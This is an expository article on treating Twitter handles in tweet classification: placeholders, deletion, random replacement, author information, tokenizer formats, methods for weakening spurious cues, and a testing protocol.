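Hiding the account usually doesn't affect sentiment classification, because a complaint about the refereeing is just as negative whether it addresses @johanson or @maria_lopez. The exception is sentiment towards a particular target, one of the twelve tasks that Antypas, Ushio and colleagues (2023) collected in *SuperTweetEval*. Replacing both accounts in "@johanson was superb and @maria_lopez was useless" with the same placeholder removes the information about who was praised.

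Identifying the target of an insult can depend entirely on the handle. Participants in a 2019 competition on offensive tweets had to classify each tweet's target, for example as an individual or an organisation. One trial tweet was "Hey @LIRR, you are disgusting", where LIRR is the Long Island Rail Road. With a placeholder instead of the handle, this looks like an insult to one person. The organisers had replaced all handles in the training data with @USER, so Cambray Roma and Podsadowski (2019), in *Bidirectional Recurrent Models for Offensive Tweet Classification*, saw little value in the placeholders and deleted them. They also removed punctuation and very common words, which would leave little more than "hey disgusting". Their best model reached a macro-F1 of 0.77 at recognising offensive tweets but only 0.52 at classifying their targets. The missing names may have contributed to the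 low score, but some kinds of target were also rare in the data.

Handles can correlate with an author's gender and still be of little use for classifying new authors. Earlier work by David Jurgens and colleagues predicted people's attributes from the messages that others sent them, so a person's contacts do carry information. But when Basile and colleagues tested a gender classifier on unseen authors, deleting the handles hardly changed its accuracy. A model trained on a few singers may mostly learn whom those singers mention. *Modeling Users and Online Communities for Abuse Detection* (Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova, 2021) describes a related finding by David Bamman and colleagues that a group of users with similar language can consist mostly of one gender without resembling that gender as a whole. Hiding handles therefore makes sense if the classifier will be used on new authors, while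 keeping them is worth considering if it will only be used on authors in its training data.

### The case for using information about users

Some researchers argue that classifiers should use information about authors openly. Lynn, Giorgi and colleagues (2019), in *Tweet Classification without the Tweet*, compared models that received a tweet, information about its author, or both. The most useful information was which of 5,000 popular accounts the author followed. The table gives F1 in percent:

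| Input | Stance | Sarcasm | Sentiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (always the most frequent label) | 54.2 | 51.2 | 28.0 |
| Tweet | 62.8 | 74.1 | 69.2 |
| Accounts followed | 61.8 | 73.1 | 42.3 |
| Tweet and accounts followed | 65.9 | 78.6 | 69.5 |

Lynn and colleagues attribute the pattern to how stable the label is. A person's stance on abortion rarely changes from one tweet to the next, whereas sentiment changes often, so knowing the author helps much more with stance.

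The sarcasm result is good evidence that such information can generalise, because no user appeared in both the training and test data. The stance data weren't split this way, but most users contributed only one tweet, so a classifier had little opportunity to recognise individuals. *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models* (2025) goes further and argues that stance belongs to the person rather than the single message.

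Larger models don't automatically benefit from seeing an author's earlier tweets. In *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026) used the same stance tweets with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training only a simple classifier on its output. Adding the earlier tweets lowered F1 from 64.3% to 63.0%. After further pretraining on texts grouped by author, the model reached 67.1% with the earlier tweets, but this gain over the tweet alone wasn't statistically significant. At least half of the authors had no earlier tweets in the data, which limited the possible gain.

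*Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse* (Sucu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains. Seven language models labelled forum posts as left or right, and adding a summary of the author's other posts raised their accuracy by 17.5 to 38.5 points. However, the correct label was the author's self-declared affiliation, and each summary included a guess at the author's political leaning, so the summary could supply the answer whatever the post was about. Without summaries, the models scored only 34% to 42.5%, which is worse than guessing between two labels, so they may often have declined to choose.

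In abuse detection, it is hard to separate useful context from recognition of individual authors. Mishra and colleagues report that adding the author's gender to a classifier for the Waseem and Hovy tweets raised F1 from 73.89% to 73.93%. Information about who follows whom raised F1 for sexist tweets from 72.1% to 82.8%. But a few people wrote most of the hateful tweets in that corpus, so an author's place in the network could just identify that author.

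Chaudhry and Lease's experiment with adding each author's latest tweets has the same problem, since most of the gain disappeared when the test authors were new. Lynn and colleagues likewise warn that a model trained on a narrow set of users will do worse on others. Some of the tweets Chaudhry and Lease added may also have been written after the tweet being classified, and a working system wouldn't have those.

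Even where information about users helps a classifier, using it can be unfair or intrusive. Mishra and colleagues warn that a classifier could learn to label everything from one gender or race as abusive. Chaudhry and Lease ask whether an old profile would always count against someone who has stopped posting hate speech, and suggest giving less weight to old tweets. They also note that some users may want to opt out and that European law gives people a right to have data erased. *Tackling Online Abuse* (2019) recommends asking whether a profile uses identity or only behaviour, whether users can see it, and what the platform will do with it.

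Handles left in the text can give a classifier some information about the author without anyone having decided to use it. A developer who adds author information as a separate input can at least turn that input off and measure the difference.

### What each treatment keeps

The table shows four ways to treat the handles in an invented tweet:

| Treatment | Text the model receives | What survives | What is lost |
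| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw handles | @johanson @maria_lopez never a penalty | Everything | Nothing |
| Single placeholder | @USER @USER never a penalty | Presence, number and position of mentions | Names, accounts, and whether two mentions are of the same account |
| Deletion | never a penalty | At most a gap in the grammar | All of the above |
| Random replacement during training | @kveldrup @tomasz_b never a penalty | Presence, number and position of mentions, and the look of a real handle | The link between particular accounts and labels |

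In the invented abuse data, 60% of abusive posts and 16.7% of harmless ones contain a mention, so mentions are 3.6 times as common in abusive posts. If @johanson is nine times as common in abusive posts as in harmless ones, a model trained on raw handles can use that ninefold difference. A placeholder or random replacement leaves only the 3.6-fold difference that all mentions share, and deletion removes that too. A placeholder can therefore remain a strong cue, as "[user]" was in one hate-speech corpus.

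*What Can We Learn From Almost a Decade of Food Tweets* (2020) describes a compromise between replacing mentions with a placeholder and deleting them. The method merges neighbouring placeholders into one and deletes any at the start or end of a tweet. This removes the number of mentions and most of their positions, but keeps sentences such as "I blame @USER for this" grammatical.

Random replacement means drawing new handles each time a post comes up in training. The handles must come from the same pool for every label, or they become a new cue. The finished model can then classify posts with their real handles intact, since it could not learn that particular accounts predict a label. However, replacement may turn a post about @NASA into one about a private individual, so the method is unsuitable for identifying whom a post targets. Cambray Roma and Podsadowski used a broader version, dropping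 words at random during training so that the model would rely less on specific ones. They report no comparison without this step, so its benefit is unclear.

When it matters which account is mentioned, one can keep only some of the names. *Modeling Proficiency with Implicit User Representations* (2021) gives the example of a post in which Elon Musk credits NASA with the success of SpaceX. If placeholders replace the handles, neither organisation is recognisable. The paper proposes using placeholders for most names but only removing the @ sign from well-known ones, so that the model can use what it has learned about "NASA". Antypas and colleagues similarly hide only the handles of unverified users, to protect their anonymity.

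Both approaches keep the handles of accounts that many people mention, which are the most likely to become cues. In the celebrity gender data, they might leave most of the problem in place. For insult detection, a developer could instead look up each account and replace its handle with "@person" or "@organisation". That would keep the information the task needs and hide which account was mentioned.

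### Matching the format a model expects

Developers can't choose a placeholder freely if they start from a model trained on tweets, because an unfamiliar format is itself a shift away from the training data. The conventions differ:

- BERTweet expects @USER and HTTPURL, with emoji spelled out as words. JHU CLSP's *Bernice*, a model for tweets in 66 languages, uses the same two placeholders.
- Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2020), in *TweetEval*, a set of seven tweet-classification tasks, anonymised mentions and removed links. The instructions for a model fine-tuned on one of those tasks, Cardiff NLP's *Twitter-roBERTa-base for Sentiment Analysis*, replace handles with @user and links with "http".
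- *SuperTweetEval* uses @user for unverified accounts and {URL} for links.
- TNER, a tool for finding names in text, keeps the account name but adds markers, so that @herbiehancock becomes {@herbiehancock@}.

The capitalization of the placeholder also matters, because a case-sensitive tokenizer may have a single token for @USER but split @user into pieces.

The published code also handles punctuation differently. Cardiff NLP's code splits a tweet at its spaces and replaces any piece that starts with @, so "@johanson:" becomes "@user" without the colon, but ".@johanson" stays unchanged because it starts with a full stop. JHU CLSP's code finds the @ sign anywhere, so it replaces both handles, but it also turns the e-mail address "me@example.com" into "me@USER.com". If a developer prepares the training posts with one program and the live posts with the other, some real handles may reach a model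 trained only on placeholders.

Nguyen and colleagues excluded retweets from BERTweet's pretraining data, so a post that starts with "RT @USER:" is probably unusual input for the model even with the right placeholder. Barbieri and colleagues similarly left out tweets with links when they trained their models on Twitter text.

More cleaning doesn't always help. When Nguyen and colleagues also used dictionaries to replace slang and misspellings with standard words, most scores fell slightly.

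### Keeping the token but weakening its influence

Rewriting posts with a language model or reweighting groups of posts can weaken a cue without deleting it everywhere. Other options are to remove only the words that seem spurious or to limit how much fine-tuning can change a token's meaning.

Wang and Culotta choose words to remove by estimating each word's treatment effect, meaning how much the word itself changes the label. For each sentence s that contains the word w, their program takes up to five words on either side and represents them with BERT. It then finds the most similar context around a different word, in a sentence s* that doesn't contain w. With labels coded as 1 and −1 and N sentences containing w, the estimated effect is

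τ(w) = (1/N) Σ (yₛ − yₛ*).

The program matches "it's refreshing to see a movie that", from a positive review, with "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one. This pair contributes 1 − (−1) = 2, which suggests that "refreshing" matters. A phrase about Spielberg's direction matches one about Kevin's direction, and both are positive, so that pair contributes 0.

Because good matches don't always exist, Wang and Culotta trained a second classifier to separate spurious words from genuine ones, using the estimated effect and other information, such as how similar the matches were. This required people to label 113 to 264 words per dataset. The classifier ranked a random spurious word above a random genuine one 66% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a set of toxic tweets, it ranked "edkrassen", evidently a Twitter handle, as the word most likely to be spurious.

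They then removed the likely spurious words from a simple sentiment classifier. On sentences where those words suggested the wrong label, AUROC rose by up to 20 points for film reviews and 30 for book reviews. On sentences where the words suggested the right label, it fell by about 20 points. The second kind of sentence was more common, so the overall score fell.

A rare handle appears in few sentences, so there is little to match, and Wang and Culotta found that many of their classifier's errors came from small samples. The method is also poorly suited to gender prediction, because two matched tweets with different labels always come from different people, who could differ in many ways besides their use of the handle.

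Chew and colleagues leave every token in the text and restrict the fine-tuning instead. They found that fine-tuning can move a spurious token's vector close to the vectors of words that express the label. Before fine-tuning on comments labelled for toxicity, the nearest neighbours of "Canada" included "Spain" and "Australia", but afterwards they were mostly insults. The vector of a handle that often accompanies abuse could presumably move the same way.

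To prevent this, Chew and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

loss = classification loss + λ Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²,

where θᵢ is one of the model's weights, θᵢ⁰ is its pretrained value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A second version penalises changes in each token's output vector. Two others leave the pretrained weights unchanged and train either the final classification layer alone or that layer and a short series of added vectors, called a prompt.

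They tested these methods on data in which, for example, every Amazon review containing "book" was positive and every review containing "movie" was negative. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. "Cue broken" refers to test texts that contain one of these words but come from data without the planted pattern, so the word suggests the right label in some and the wrong label in others.

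| Training method | Amazon, cue as in training | Amazon, cue broken | CivilComments, cue as in training | CivilComments, cue broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7 | 53.3 | 86.5 | 50.3 |
| Classification layer only | 89.5 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 70.3 |
| Penalty on output vectors | 92.9 | 85.7 | 78.9 | 73.4 |
| Penalty on weights | 95.3 | 91.3 | 84.8 | 80.9 |
| Trained prompt | 94.2 | 92.9 | 82.5 | 78.2 |
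| Ordinary fine-tuning on data without the planted cue | 94.8 | 95.6 | 85.2 | 82.2 |

The penalty on weights recovered most of the lost accuracy and lowered accuracy by less than two points when the cue still predicted the label. Training a prompt did slightly better on the Amazon reviews but took 100 passes over the data, compared with six for ordinary fine-tuning. The penalties need a suitable λ, and Chew and colleagues tried values from 1 to 20,000. A higher λ tends to improve robustness but reduce accuracy on ordinary test data, so a developer who tunes it only on ordinary data will probably set it too low.

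These are the most promising results for keeping handles in the text, but the planted cues were common English words with clear pretrained meanings. BERT's tokenizer splits "@johanson" into fragments, one of which already suggests a man's name. Staying close to the pretrained model would preserve that association, and a gender classifier could still use it.

### A protocol for practitioners

Before choosing a treatment, a developer should write down whose posts the classifier will label and whether the label describes the text, its target or its author. The following steps then test the choice:

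1. Split the data by author. Apply every treatment first, and drop any post that becomes empty or a duplicate under one of them from all versions. Every model then trains and is tested on the same posts.
2. Train a model on raw handles and tabulate its error rates by label and by whether the post contains a mention. Do the same for any handle that is frequent enough.
3. Change the handles in the test posts without retraining. Compare the effect with that of unseen handles, neutral words and random edits of the same size, and record changes in probability as well as flips.
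4. Retrain under each treatment with at least five seeds. Test every model on the same posts, both with and without handles. Three runs can be too few: when Barbieri and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa three times to detect irony, the F1 had a standard deviation of 5 points.
5. Test on posts from another source or a later period. In the same study, a hate-speech classifier's macro-F1 fell from 77.8% on validation tweets to 52.3% on test tweets from a different period.
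6. Report the scores for every treatment, including the ones that did worse, with the spread across seeds, the error rates for each group of posts and the results on the other source.

For sentiment classification, a placeholder in the model's expected format is a sensible default if the treatments score about equally on new authors and new sources. It keeps sentences grammatical and hides the names of the people mentioned. For identifying the target of an insult, a version that keeps the type of account is also worth testing. For gender prediction, deletion is worth testing against the placeholder, because the number of mentions may reflect the habits of the particular authors in the training data.
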